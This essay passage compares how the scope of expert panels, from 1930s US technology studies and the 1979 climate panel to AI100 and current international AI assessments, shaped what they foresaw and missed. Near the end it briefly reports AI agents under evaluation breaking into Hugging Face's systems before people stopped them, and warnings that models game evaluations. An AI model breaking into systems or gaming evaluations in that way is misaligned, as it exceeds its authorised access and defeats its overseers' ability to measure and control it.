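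All of these later became important. Lewis (2005) called the OTA report's concerns "amazingly accurate" in a student essay also titled *Computer-Based National Information Systems*. This is weak evidence because it is one reader's impression, but the list supports it.

The general study did less well on the effects that the mail study had omitted:

| Effect missing from the 1982 mail study | OTA's 1981 general study |
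|---|---|
| Advertisers send unwanted messages to millions at almost no cost | Not among the issues in its summary |
| Criminals use false messages to steal passwords and money | Named computer crime in general, without analysing it in detail |
| Employees answer work messages in the evening and on holiday | Named only a change in "working patterns" |
| Colleagues in different countries work together every day | Described networks through which distant groups could share work, and legal conflicts over data that crossed borders |
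| An e-mail address becomes the key to a person's other accounts | Not among the issues in its summary |

The general study foresaw two of the five under generous scoring and none under strict scoring. Breadth made it easier for OTA to name a kind of effect without saying what would happen. It wrote, for example, that information technology would probably change work, education, entertainment and political decisions over two decades. If that counted as a forecast of evening e-mail, any panel could get a perfect score by being vague enough.

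OTA also did not examine the largest questions closely. It reported the view of some social scientists that computers might change society as dramatically as the printing press had, but said the study had not tried to address these questions in detail. Its forecasts for specific dates were no better than those in narrower studies. OTA expected most computers, even small ones, to be on a network at least part of the time by the end of the 1980s, but most home computers were still not networked in 1990.

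The general study also gives some reason to doubt that scope caused the error in the mail forecast. OTA had expected the mail to shrink, but businesses posted far more of it, probably with help from computerised mailing lists. OTA mentioned these lists in 1981 when it discussed conflicts between the commercial value of information and privacy. It objected that companies could compile them from other firms' records without the consent of the people listed. The same advisers saw both this discussion and the narrow study's mail forecast, but OTA did not consider in either study that the lists could increase the mail.

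The comparison is flawed because the two studies were not independent. The general study came out 11 months before the mail study, and according to the mail study's foreword, the two should be read together. Some topics were therefore missing from the mail study because the general study covered them. That excuses OTA's staff, but a member of Congress who read only the mail study still had no warning about those topics.

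### A very broad report

The US government's National Resources Committee addressed a much wider question than any OTA took on in *Technological trends and national policy, including the social implications of new inventions* (1937). A subcommittee under William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, produced the report, which Time's *Whither Technology?* put at 450,000 words.

Ogburn's group covered nine fields: agriculture, mining, transport, communication, power, chemicals, electrical goods, metals and construction. It picked out 13 inventions as deserving attention for their likely social effects. Television, plastics, synthetic rubber, air conditioning, artificial fibres and the mechanical cotton picker all became important. Others, such as growing crops in trays and making petrol from coal, never mattered much in the United States.

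The cotton picker is the best argument for the group's broad scope. Ogburn warned that it could put southern farm workers out of work and send them to northern and western cities, with severe effects on black families. Several million black Americans left the South between 1940 and 1970, partly because of the machine. A study of farm equipment for the Department of Agriculture might well have considered only the price of cotton.

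Critics of the 1937 report usually say that it missed nuclear energy, jet engines, antibiotics and computers. Even if they are right about all four, the omissions had different causes:

| Technology | What people knew by the middle of 1937 |
|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Leo Szilard had patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction but knew of no element that would sustain one. Uranium fission was still unknown. |
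| Jet engines | Whittle and von Ohain had just run their first engines, but very few people knew. |
| Antibiotics | Alexander Fleming had described penicillin in 1929, but nobody could yet make enough to treat a patient. Sulfa drugs, which are chemically different, were already curing infections. |
| Computers | Alan Turing had just published the theory of a general-purpose computing machine. Nobody had built an electronic one. |

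A panel that forecast atomic power in 1937 would have been right by luck, because nobody had good grounds for that forecast until chemists in Berlin discovered fission in December 1938. Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, had dismissed the idea of atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933.

Whittle's patent was public, so a panel could have learned about the jet engine but would probably have dismissed the idea, as most American engine experts did when they heard similar proposals. A panel would have been even less likely to foresee computers, because Turing's paper was about a problem in mathematical logic and few engineers would have read it.

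The failure to foresee antibiotics comes closest to being a failure of scope. Although the report covered technology in general and ran to 450,000 words, medicine was not one of its nine fields, so no chapter had the task of looking at new drugs. Doctors already had strong evidence that chemicals could cure infections. In December 1936, for example, a sulfa drug had cured the president's son of a serious throat infection. A chapter on medicine could reasonably have forecast many more such drugs, though not penicillin.

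Events soon overturned another assumption of Ogburn's group, that inventions always give some warning and take an average of about 30 years from their beginnings to affect society. On that view, a careful observer in 1937 could already see the technologies of the 1950s and 1960s. The jet engine roughly fits, since Whittle applied for a patent in 1930 and jet airliners became common around 1960. But nuclear fission went from discovery to a weapon in less than seven years, and penicillin from a laboratory observation to mass production in about 16. The Second World War shortened both intervals because governments paid for development on a scale the group had no reason to expect.

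### The case for a narrow question

The 1979 climate panel deliberately answered a smaller question than the White House had asked. President Carter's science office wanted an independent judgment on whether carbon dioxide from burning fuel would change the climate. The Academy asked the panel, among other things, to summarise the best current understanding of the issue for policymakers, which left room for advice on energy. Such advice was relevant because Carter had proposed a huge programme to make synthetic fuels, partly from coal, eight days before the panel met.

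The nine scientists, led by the meteorologist Jule Charney of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. They explained in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* that they did not consider themselves competent to predict how human society would develop, and that another scientific body had just reviewed the role of forests and soils. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board that oversaw them, added that a complete assessment would be long and difficult, but that it seemed feasible to start by asking how well scientists could project the effect on climate if carbon dioxide rose on a known schedule.

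The panel's reasoning ran as follows:

1. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 extra watts of heat for every square metre of the Earth's surface, give or take a quarter.
2. The air warms and holds more water vapour, which traps still more heat.
3. Other changes, such as more low cloud, could reduce the warming. The panel examined every such effect it knew of and found none as strong as the effect of the water vapour.
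4. The more realistic computer models gave a warming of 2–3.5°C. Allowing for their faults, the panel estimated 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C either way.

Charney and colleagues also warned that the deep ocean might absorb enough heat to delay the warming by decades. People might therefore see no clear sign of it until a substantial change was already inevitable.

This forecast was bold for its time. According to the World Economic Forum's *Scientists predicted climate change 40 years ago, so why didn't we act* (2019), the world had, if anything, cooled since mid-century, and some journalists were speculating about an ice age.

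The estimate has held up well. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also gave a best estimate of 3°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 2.5–4°C. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate: Perspectives on a Scientific Assessment*, a review by climate scientists, concluded that many of the original panel's findings were still valid after 30 more years of research.

A rough calculation against the temperature record agrees. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, so

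warming = S × log<sub>2</sub>(C ÷ C<sub>0</sub>)

where S is the warming for a doubling, C<sub>0</sub> is the starting concentration and C is the later one. The concentration rose from 334 parts per million in 1979 to about 427 in 2025. With S at 3°C, the formula gives 1.1°C, and the world actually warmed by about 0.9°C. The match is partly luck, because the ocean's delay and air pollution held the temperature down while other greenhouse gases pushed it up.

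Charney and colleagues also calculated that the carbon dioxide concentration would double in about 2030 if fossil fuel use grew by 4% a year, and 15 to 20 years later if it grew by 2%. Emissions have grown by about 1.5% a year, and the concentration is now only about 50% above its pre-industrial level. The conditional projection was therefore sound, because slower growth has delayed the doubling, but 2030 would have been badly wrong as an unconditional prediction.

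The panel succeeded in telling the president how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would warm the world, but its conclusions did not cover sea level, harvests, other greenhouse gases or whether to make fuel from coal. It therefore covered few of the effects of climate change. Unlike the 1966 translation report, however, the panel's report explained next to its answer what it had left out and why.

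### What the wider climate study added

In the Energy Security Act of 1980, which funded synthetic fuels, Congress also called for a comprehensive Academy study of carbon dioxide. William Nierenberg, a physicist who directed the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, chaired the committee. Its report, the National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983), had chapters on energy use, farming, water supply, sea level and policy, each signed by its own writers.

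The wide study took its central physical estimate from the narrow one. Its climate chapter, by Joseph Smagorinsky, opens with excerpts from the Charney report and from a 1982 National Academies follow-up that he had led. The follow-up reexamined Charney's questions and, like the Charney report, assumed a level of carbon dioxide instead of predicting one.

Nierenberg's committee then added what Charney's panel had left out. It expected sea level to rise by about 70 centimetres over the following century and thought carbon dioxide would most probably double in the third quarter of the twenty-first century, a date that still looks reasonable.

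People still argue about the committee's advice to be cautious and do more research instead of moving away from fossil fuels early. Some historians of science say that Nierenberg's committee turned a scientific consensus about serious harm into an open debate, and that its overview relied on two economists' view that people would adapt. Defenders of the report, including Nierenberg's son, reply that the whole committee stood behind the text and that its advice was ordinary for the time.

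The two sides disagree mainly about matters outside Charney's question, such as how well societies would adapt and how soon governments should act. Scientists could check the estimate of 3°C against models and, later, against the temperature record. The 1983 committee had no comparable way to determine how much a government should spend to protect people who would be alive in 2080, so the answer depended heavily on who sat on the committee. The wider charge let the committee cover more of the problem, but it also included questions that the evidence could not settle.

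In the National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science*, one of the organisation's directors points out that later reports answered questions scientists had posed in earlier ones. This favours asking narrow questions one after another. But the Academies were judging their own work, and the sequence was slow. Yearly global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have nearly doubled since 1979.

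### Other explanations for the misses

William Ascher's *Forecasting* (1978) offers the strongest rival explanation to narrow scope, which is that forecasters relied on poor assumptions. Ascher compared decades of American forecasts of population, the economy, energy, transport and technology with what happened. A forecast's core assumptions affected its accuracy more than its method did, because even an elaborate model only produces what its assumptions imply. Forecasters also kept using assumptions after new data had contradicted them, which Ascher called "assumption drag". Population forecasters, for example, went on assuming low birth rates after the baby boom had begun.

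The mail forecast fits this account well. OTA kept to the long-run growth rate of 2% a year even though growth had averaged 3% since 1947. Growth had, however, slowed to about 1% in the early 1970s. The 1940 gas turbine committee likewise relied on the weight of industrial machines, and Ogburn's group on its 30-year interval.

Scope and outdated assumptions are hard to separate completely. A panel has to make assumptions about whatever it does not study, as OTA did about advertising and banking, and the easiest is that the past will continue. A narrow scope can therefore cause an outdated assumption. But OTA's wider study of 1981 did not correct the agency's outdated assumption, and Ogburn's group chose its 30-year rule even though its subject had almost no limits.

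Lack of expertise explains less of the misses than one might expect. The 1940 committee included Theodore von Kármán, one of the world's leading experts on flight. OTA's panel included people who had built and studied the systems whose effects the mail study left out. Experts on a panel tend to answer the question they are given. Of these panels, only Charney's explicitly declined a question because its members lacked the right knowledge.

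There is even less evidence that seeking consensus caused the misses. Ogburn's group and Nierenberg's committee both published signed chapters, and OTA never required its advisers to agree, yet all three left things out or reached disputed conclusions. Charney's nine scientists agreed and were right.

Several misses resulted from decisions that governments made after a panel had reported. The war sped up nuclear energy, penicillin and the jet engine. Postal discounts encouraged businesses to send more mail. Ascher found that forecasters did worse on technologies that depended on large government programmes than on those, like computers, that improved through many small steps. A panel cannot be expected to know about decisions nobody has made yet, but it can say which decisions its forecast depends on.

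### How much scope explains in each case

The table applies the three conditions to the main cases. The last column is a judgment, since nobody can rerun a panel with a different charge.

| Panel and what it missed | Could people have foreseen it? | Would a wider study have caught it? | How much scope explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1937, nuclear energy | No | No | Nothing |
| 1937, new drugs against infection | Partly | Probably, with a chapter on medicine | Some |
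| 1940, jet aircraft | Partly, but secrecy hid the best evidence | Doubtful, since most experts shared the committee's view | Little |
| 1966, translation for people outside government | Yes | Probably | Most |
| 1979, sea level and farming | Yes | Yes, as the 1983 study did | Nearly all |
| 1982, growth of the mail | Partly | Doubtful, since the 1981 study did not | Little |
| 1982, teamwork at a distance | Yes | Partly, as the 1981 study did | Much |
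| 1982, unwanted electronic advertising | Yes | Doubtful, since the 1981 study did not list it | Some |
| 1984, factory jobs lost to imports | Partly | Partly, since OTA soon studied trade and automation together | Some |
| 1996, the internet's effects on society | Partly | Partly | Much |

Scope explains omissions much better than it explains wrong forecasts. OTA's error about the volume of mail and the 1940 committee's error about aircraft both came mainly from what their members believed. Scope matters most when someone already has evidence of an effect but the panel has no reason to ask for it.

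Rewriting the charge would have fixed only some of these omissions, because the 1966 translation committee and Charney's 1979 panel both had broad charges and narrowed the question themselves. The committee followed the interests of the agencies funding it, and the panel kept to what its members knew. A sponsor that wanted more from either group would have had to choose different members, allow more time or commission a second study.

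## The 2016 AI100 forecast checked in 2026

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which Stanford University launched in 2014, appoints a new panel of experts about every five years to assess what AI can do and how it affects society. Panels reported in 2016, 2021 and 2026, giving AI100 the longest record of any repeated assessment of AI.

AI100 runs on an endowment and has no government client, so its panels face no pressure to stay within a sponsoring agency's legal remit. The first panel still worked within narrow limits, partly because it was in a hurry.

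### A typical North American city in 2030

A standing committee of researchers writes each panel's charge. For the first report, it considered a general survey of AI or a close study of one technology or one field, such as health care, but chose daily life in cities, where many AI technologies were likely to be used together. It asked the panel what advances AI might make over 15 years, how they might change urban life, and what researchers and lawmakers should do in response. The committee chose North American cities because the panel had no time to consider how much cities vary around the world.

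Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, led the 17-member panel. The members themselves limited the study to eight domains where they thought AI had or would have the greatest impact: transport, health care, education, low-resource communities, public safety and security, employment, home and service robots, and entertainment. They also excluded military uses.

In its overview of the 2016 report, AI100 wrote that none of the approaches the panel considered suggested "there is currently a 'general purpose' AI". The panel meant a single system that could do many unrelated tasks. (It did think AI was becoming a general-purpose technology in the economists' sense, like electricity.) Members believed that every application needed its own system and years of focused research. This was true in 2016, but they also relied on it in their forecasts for 2030.

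### The forecasts so far

Any verdict in 2026 is provisional because the 2016 forecast was for 2030. Under the 30% rule used in the American defence studies, it could succeed as late as 2034.

The panel made its boldest predictions about transport. In *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, Stone, Brooks and colleagues (2016) wrote that autonomous transportation "will soon be commonplace". They expected city-dwellers to own fewer cars and live further from work, and thought flying vehicles were likely by 2030. In the overview, they also wrote that traffic jams and parking problems would become obsolete.

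Driverless taxis now work, but they are not commonplace. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo, the largest American operator, gives more than half a million driverless rides a week. Americans take hundreds of millions of car trips a day, so Waymo provides far fewer than one in a thousand of them. The panel was right that cars would become better drivers than people, at least on the roads Waymo uses. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Freeways are harder. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from them after several of its cars entered a construction closure, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide.

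The predicted effects on cities have not appeared. Americans own more cars than in 2016 and still sit in traffic. Many people did move further from their workplaces after 2020, but because they could work from home. A scorer who looked only at outcomes would credit the panel with foreseeing a change that AI did not cause. The forecast also gives no date for "soon", so it is already wrong if "soon" means within five years, but can't yet be judged if it means by 2030.

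The panel's cautious forecast for home robots has held up well. It expected technical constraints and the cost of reliable machinery to limit commercial robots to narrow jobs for the foreseeable future. The robots people buy for their homes still mostly vacuum, mop or mow. Elsewhere, the panel said personal robots were likely in the typical city of 2030, which is hard to reconcile with its cautious forecast. A few companies have begun taking orders for humanoid household robots, so the bolder forecast could still come true.

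The health care forecast is mostly conditional. The panel wrote that AI "could improve health outcomes" for millions of people if doctors and patients came to trust it and if governments and companies removed obstacles to sharing data. The panel expected much from wearable monitors, phone apps and hospital robots. One of the quickest successes has been in paperwork. The AI Track's *Stanford AI Index 2026 Finds Faster AI Progress, Bigger Costs* reports that many hospitals adopted software in 2025 that writes up doctors' notes, and that doctors in several hospital systems spent up to 83% less time on them. The AI Index is a yearly collection of data that AI100 spun off. The 83% figure is the best result, not the usual one, and it measures time saved rather than patients' health. The forecast is on course, but it was so loose that almost any outcome would have fit it.

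In education the panel expected the use of AI technologies in classrooms and homes to expand significantly, "provided they can be meaningfully integrated with face-to-face learning". Use has expanded, and four in five university students now use generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, according to OODA Loop's *The 2026 AI Index Report*. Integration has lagged. Stark Insider (2026) reports that only half of American middle and high schools have a policy on AI. The panel described interactive tutors built to teach science, mathematics or languages, but students mostly took up general chatbots, which can explain an essay question and also write the essay.

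The panel's main forecast about work was that AI would replace tasks more than jobs in the near term, which fairly described the first several years. It said AI was "poised" to replace taxi and truck drivers, but most of them still have their jobs. According to MediaWell's summary, *Introducing the 2026 AI Index Report*, disruption instead reached young workers first. The panel warned that new jobs are harder to imagine than the jobs that will disappear, but it also had trouble predicting which jobs would disappear.

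It also expected AI to lower the cost of many goods and services, "effectively making everyone better off". The evidence is divided. The Index estimated that generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to American consumers by early 2026, or about $500 a person, according to The AI Track. Constantin (2026) reports in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* that the third AI100 panel found no effect in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Both can be true, because much of the benefit comes from free or very cheap services, which national accounts barely count.

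Police and border agencies use more cameras, drones and fraud-detection software, as the panel forecast, but predictive policing has declined since Los Angeles dropped its programme in 2020. Entertainment has become more personalised and interactive. For low-resource communities, the panel described what AI could do with better funding, so there is no forecast to check.

Most of the forecasts are therefore holding up, though many gave only a direction of change. The transport forecast was the most specific, and it is the furthest behind.

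### What the 2021 panel noticed

The second panel, led by Michael Littman of Brown University, added notes to the online text of the 2016 report that compare the two reports without marking forecasts right or wrong. In a summary, *Annotations on the 2016 Report*, Littman, Ajunwa and Berger (2021) found that the panels differed most in how they wrote about harm. The 2016 panel treated most harms as possibilities and balanced them against the better future that careful deployment could bring. On predictive policing, for example, it worried that police might monitor innocent people but added that well-designed tools might reduce human bias. The 2021 panel thought many of the harms were no longer hypothetical and that better technology alone would not solve them.

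ActuIA quotes Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar on the 2021 panel, as saying that the first report "only briefly addressed risks and challenges". The charge for the first report did not require such brief treatment, since it had asked its panel to deliberate on ethical and policy challenges.

### What fell outside

Five developments that matter a great deal in 2026 are missing from the 2016 forecasts, or appear there only in part:

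| Development | What the 2016 panel did with it | Category | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbots, and agents that carry out long tasks alone | Expected people to talk to machines, but thought each system would be specialised | Omission | View of AI as separate systems |
| AI that proves new mathematics | Had no domain for research | Omission | View of AI as separate systems, then the list of domains |
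| Synthetic images, audio and video that pass as real | Named computer-made music and 3D scenes, as entertainment | Omission | List of domains |
| AI that finds and exploits flaws in software | Named AI only as a help to defenders, as in detecting fraud | Omission | List of domains |
| Military AI | Said it was out of scope | Stated exclusion | Decision about scope |

The first row is the most serious. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford HAI, the institute that administers AI100, generative AI reached nearly 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The panel did mention general-purpose AI, so chatbots are not strictly an omission, but it said only that nobody had such a system and named none of the effects one would have.

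The panel believed that each AI application would need a specialised system and years of dedicated research, which also explains why its list of domains seemed sufficient. On that assumption, a field where few people were doing such research in 2016 would change little by 2030, and the panel could safely leave it out. The reasoning fails once a single model can translate, write software, tutor a child and draft a contract. Improving that model can affect many fields at once, including those where nobody had set out to apply AI.

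The panel is hard to blame for this. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017, and in 2018 the project's leaders still regarded general-purpose AI as science fiction. A wider mandate would probably have produced the same remark, since the panel was stating its own view of AI and had not been told to leave the matter out.

Mathematics allows a partial test because the 2021 panel had a broader charge. It reviewed a set of grand challenges that the computer scientist Raj Reddy had posed decades earlier. The panel counted a world-champion chess machine and a translating telephone as fully or largely achieved, but listed mathematical discovery among those still open. By November 2026 OpenAI's AI had proved the Yang–Mills problem, a famous question about the mathematical foundations of particle physics. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking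 the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reports that company-appointed physicists had affirmed the computer-checked version, and that the written proof runs to 1,147 pages. The 2021 panel considered mathematical discovery and described its status correctly, but gave readers little warning that such a proof was five years away.

The panel could have foreseen synthetic media much more easily. Months before the 2016 report came out, researchers had demonstrated software that transferred one person's facial expressions onto video of another in real time. The panel noted that computers could generate 3D scenes from a written description. Because it treated this as entertainment, it did not ask what would happen in courtrooms or newsrooms when anyone could fake a recording. By 2021, the second panel counted image and video generation among the field's major advances (AI100, *SQ2. What are the most important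 advances in AI?*) and, according to GeekWire, listed deepfakes among the risks.

Cybersecurity is similar. In August 2016, a month before the report appeared, the US Defense Department's research agency held a contest in which seven computer systems attacked and repaired software without human help. The panel's public safety and security domain could easily have included such systems, but its examples were mostly the concerns of a city police force.

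Of the five, only military AI was explicitly excluded. In the preface to AI100's second report, *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), the standing committee repeated that the first study had not covered the subject and admitted that no single charge could cover everything.

Limiting the forecast to a North American city caused it to miss less than the other two limits did, because people use chatbots, fake videos and insecure software in cities as much as anywhere. The limit did exclude anything that happens between countries or far from cities. The 2021 panel added the rivalry between governments over AI, and the 2026 panel added the data centres that strain supplies of electricity and fresh water.

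### Twelve questions instead of eight domains

In 2019 the standing committee changed the method by giving the second panel twelve "standing questions" for later panels to answer again. It did so because Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who founded AI100, had observed that it takes at least two points to define a line. Stanford HAI quotes Stone, by then the committee's chair, calling the result a "wonderful template" for future panels.

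The questions do not name sectors. AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (2021) gives several of them, including:

- What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?
- How has public sentiment towards AI evolved, and how should we inform and educate the public?
- How should governments act to ensure AI is developed and used responsibly?

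The old method included a development only if it fit one of the eight domains, whereas the new one lets a panel decide what belongs in each answer as it writes. The 2021 panel could therefore use lethal autonomous weapons as a case study for the question about governments, although there was no military domain. The panel also had to revisit the assumption that had misled its predecessor, because it was asked about general AI. It discussed transformers and systems that learn from unlabelled data, both of which turned out to be important.

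One drawback of open questions is that a panel can answer them with whatever its members already have in mind, so a missing topic is hard to notice. Another is that most of the questions are about the present or about what people should do, so they yield fewer dated forecasts than "life in 2030" did, leaving less to check later.

### The third panel's view

The third panel, 12 people under Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford, published *AI Goes Mainstream* on 10 November 2026. It covered all five of the developments missing from 2016. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists its twelve takeaways. The panel concluded that:

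- AI was transforming mathematics, software development and the creative industries, which people had believed to be beyond its reach;
- cybersecurity had become a major area of risk;
- military AI had gone from speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts";
- synthetic media had ended the assumption that photographs and recordings are inherently trustworthy evidence.

Constantin quotes Wooldridge as saying that since 2021 general-purpose tools had gone from "a point of speculation to an everyday reality". The first panel had found no sign of such tools. It had also opened its overview by calling the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels fictional, but the third panel found that some risks "once seen as pure science fiction" were now emerging.

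The takeaways can also serve as a rough list of what mattered, written by people who were not assessing the 2016 report. The first panel's overview anticipated few of them. It mentioned computer-made music and called for public debate about how to share AI's benefits, but it did not mention the change in scientific research, the huge investment in infrastructure or the concentration of leading AI work in a few American and Chinese organisations. This comparison is only suggestive, because several takeaways are judgments about the state of the field rather than effects that a panel could have forecast.

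The third panel wrote that few people had predicted where AI would be, "even five years ago". That includes the 2021 panel, which had the wider charge and the open questions. Evidence existed by then, since OpenAI researchers had published measurements in January 2020 showing that language models improve at a predictable rate as they get more data and computing power. But few people worked out what that trend would mean for work, science or war. The third panel advised readers to expect as much surprise in the next five years if the pace continues. idw's *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026) reports the panel's more specific warning that other fields whose members consider them immune will probably soon change fundamentally too.

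### Is scaling running out?

The third panel made one claim about the direction of AI that can already be tested against other evidence. It credited the main advances of the past five years to scaling, which means building AI with ever more data and computing power, but wrote that scaling was now running into limits on both. As Constantin describes the reasoning, developers are short of new, high-quality data, and the computing power for leading models costs too much. The panel expected progress to come instead from better algorithms, smaller models and systems that spend longer reasoning about each answer.

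Twelve days after the report came out, OpenAI published its record of loss during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

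This is the opposite of what we would expect from standard scaling laws, under which each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by roughly the same proportion. If the cut is 10%, loss falls from 100 to 90, then to 81, then to about 73, which are improvements of 10, 9 and about 8 points. With steady growth in computing power, improvement should therefore slow gradually.

The two findings are compatible if better algorithms caused the acceleration, because the panel expected algorithms to matter more as data and computing power ran short. But the panel also thought the frontier was moving from pretraining towards reasoning, and in OpenAI's record pretraining sped up. The record covers only OpenAI's models, tested on its own code, so other developers may not have seen the same gain. A reader who took "running into constraints" to mean that progress in pretraining was slowing would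 have been wrong about OpenAI before the month ended. The panel had warned that its report would "be out of date by the time you read it."

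## What current AI assessments leave out

Several other groups now assess AI, some of them much more often than AI100:

| Assessment | Commissioned by | How far ahead it looks | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | The UK government, after an international summit in 2023 | Capabilities to 2030 | Yearly, with shorter updates in between |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN General Assembly | No set year | Yearly report, plus briefs on single topics |
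| National Academies on AI and work | The National Science Foundation, in 2024 on the orders of Congress | No set year | Reports in 2017 and 2024 |
| National Academies on AI in the life sciences | The Defense Department, under a 2023 executive order | Present tools, and what could change them | One report, in 2025 |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it | Mostly 2030, with some questions to 2040 | Monthly surveys |

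### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023, governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England agreed to support a shared scientific account of the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the project. In the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio (2025) and a group of 96 experts covered only general-purpose AI. They left out "narrow" AI, which does one kind of task, though they noted that it can cause biased hiring decisions and car crashes. They also left autonomous weapons to other forums and did not try to assess all of AI's benefits.

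*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) has a narrower scope than the 2025 edition. It covers only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of what AI can do. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as dropped subjects. Market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research also lost the sections they had in 2025, but the footnote does not list them.

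The Safety Report gave two reasons for narrowing its scope: careful analysis is most useful where the evidence is thinnest, and a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the new UN panel. But the panel had published nothing by February 2026, so nobody could tell whether it would cover the subjects the Safety Report had dropped.

The sponsor's remit may also have influenced the report's scope. The report's secretariat sits in the UK AI Security Institute, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the writers had full discretion over the text and narrowed it after wide consultation, so the similarity between the report's scope and the institute's remit is weak evidence of influence.

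One later development fell well within the scope of the 2026 Safety Report. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The report had chapters on cyberattacks and loss of control, and Bengio and colleagues had warned that models were finding loopholes in evaluations more often. They also thought that the systems of the time could not yet cause a loss of control, which they defined as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. People stopped the agents, so the incident does not contradict that assessment.

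The newer report's scope excludes the strain that data centres put on electricity and water supplies, although the 2025 edition had a section on the environment. Readers can learn more about this subject from the older report.

The cutoff date for evidence also limits these reports. The 2025 edition covers evidence published before 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI announced test results for its o3 model, which did far better than earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio, the chair, added a note admitting that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought one of those tests out of reach. The results were within the report's scope but came about two weeks after the cutoff. The team later published two short updates, in October and November 2025, so that readers would not have to wait a year for such news.

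The 2026 edition includes four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to faster progress. They help governments plan, but together they allow for almost any outcome, so nobody will be able to score them as a forecast.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 in its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must publish one summary report a year, may add briefs on single topics, and update the Assembly up to twice a year.

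Current AI assessments cover the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI in any sector, with two limits. Committee members synthesise existing research, so it is hard for them to include an effect that nobody has studied. They also may not deal with military uses.

Diplomats tightened the panel's exclusion of military matters during negotiations. The United Nations' June draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), used the words "non-military domain" only to describe an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact. By 17 July, the draft applied them to the panel's own activities, and the Assembly kept that wording.

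In a preliminary report of July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) quoted the limit and concluded that it also ruled out some work on chemical and biological weapons. The exclusion is explicit, but its boundary is hard to draw in practice. The panel described how Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The panel's scope would cover criminals who used such a flaw to attack a hospital, but not an army that did the same.

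The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI responded quickly to the Hugging Face breach, publishing its first brief on 21 September. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), sets out three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. The panel found all three in the breach. It defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. That definition is broader than the Safety Report's, so the same incident comes closer to counting as a loss of control under the panel's definition than under the report's.

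By 20 November the UN Innovation Network had listed another of the panel's briefs, the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, so the panel had published at least three documents in its first five months of reporting. Military AI remained outside the panel's scope, although the third AI100 panel had by then described it as transforming active conflicts.

The UN panel took up most of what the Safety Report dropped. It covered bias, privacy and environmental damage, planned a brief on the environment, and raised copyright as a question for further study. But the two groups are less independent than this suggests. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, and at least four other members (Hoda Heidari, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf) worked on or advised one or both editions of the Safety Report. OTA's 1981 and 1982 studies had the same advisers, and neither study corrected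 the other's assumption about the mail.

### The National Academies on work and on biology

Two National Academies committees, both led by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, have studied AI and jobs. Their reports are *Information Technology and the U.S. Workforce* (2017) and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2024). Congress ordered the second study in a defence spending law. Both studies were about the American workforce, and much of the task was to identify the data and research the country needed.

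The scope of the 2017 study covered the arrival of chatbots in offices after 2022, and the scope of the 2024 study covered the trouble that young workers have had. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson and two colleagues reported that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sets this kind of American evidence beside Danish data that show almost no effect on hours, wages or hiring, so the cause is still in dispute.

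Neither study covered people's use of the same chatbots for company. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI companion apps had tens of millions of users, a small share of whom showed signs of increased loneliness. A committee on the workforce had no reason to look into this. The limit to one country also matters, because research on AI and jobs already leans towards rich countries, large firms and formal work. The UN panel warned that policies based on such research may not suit the places where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

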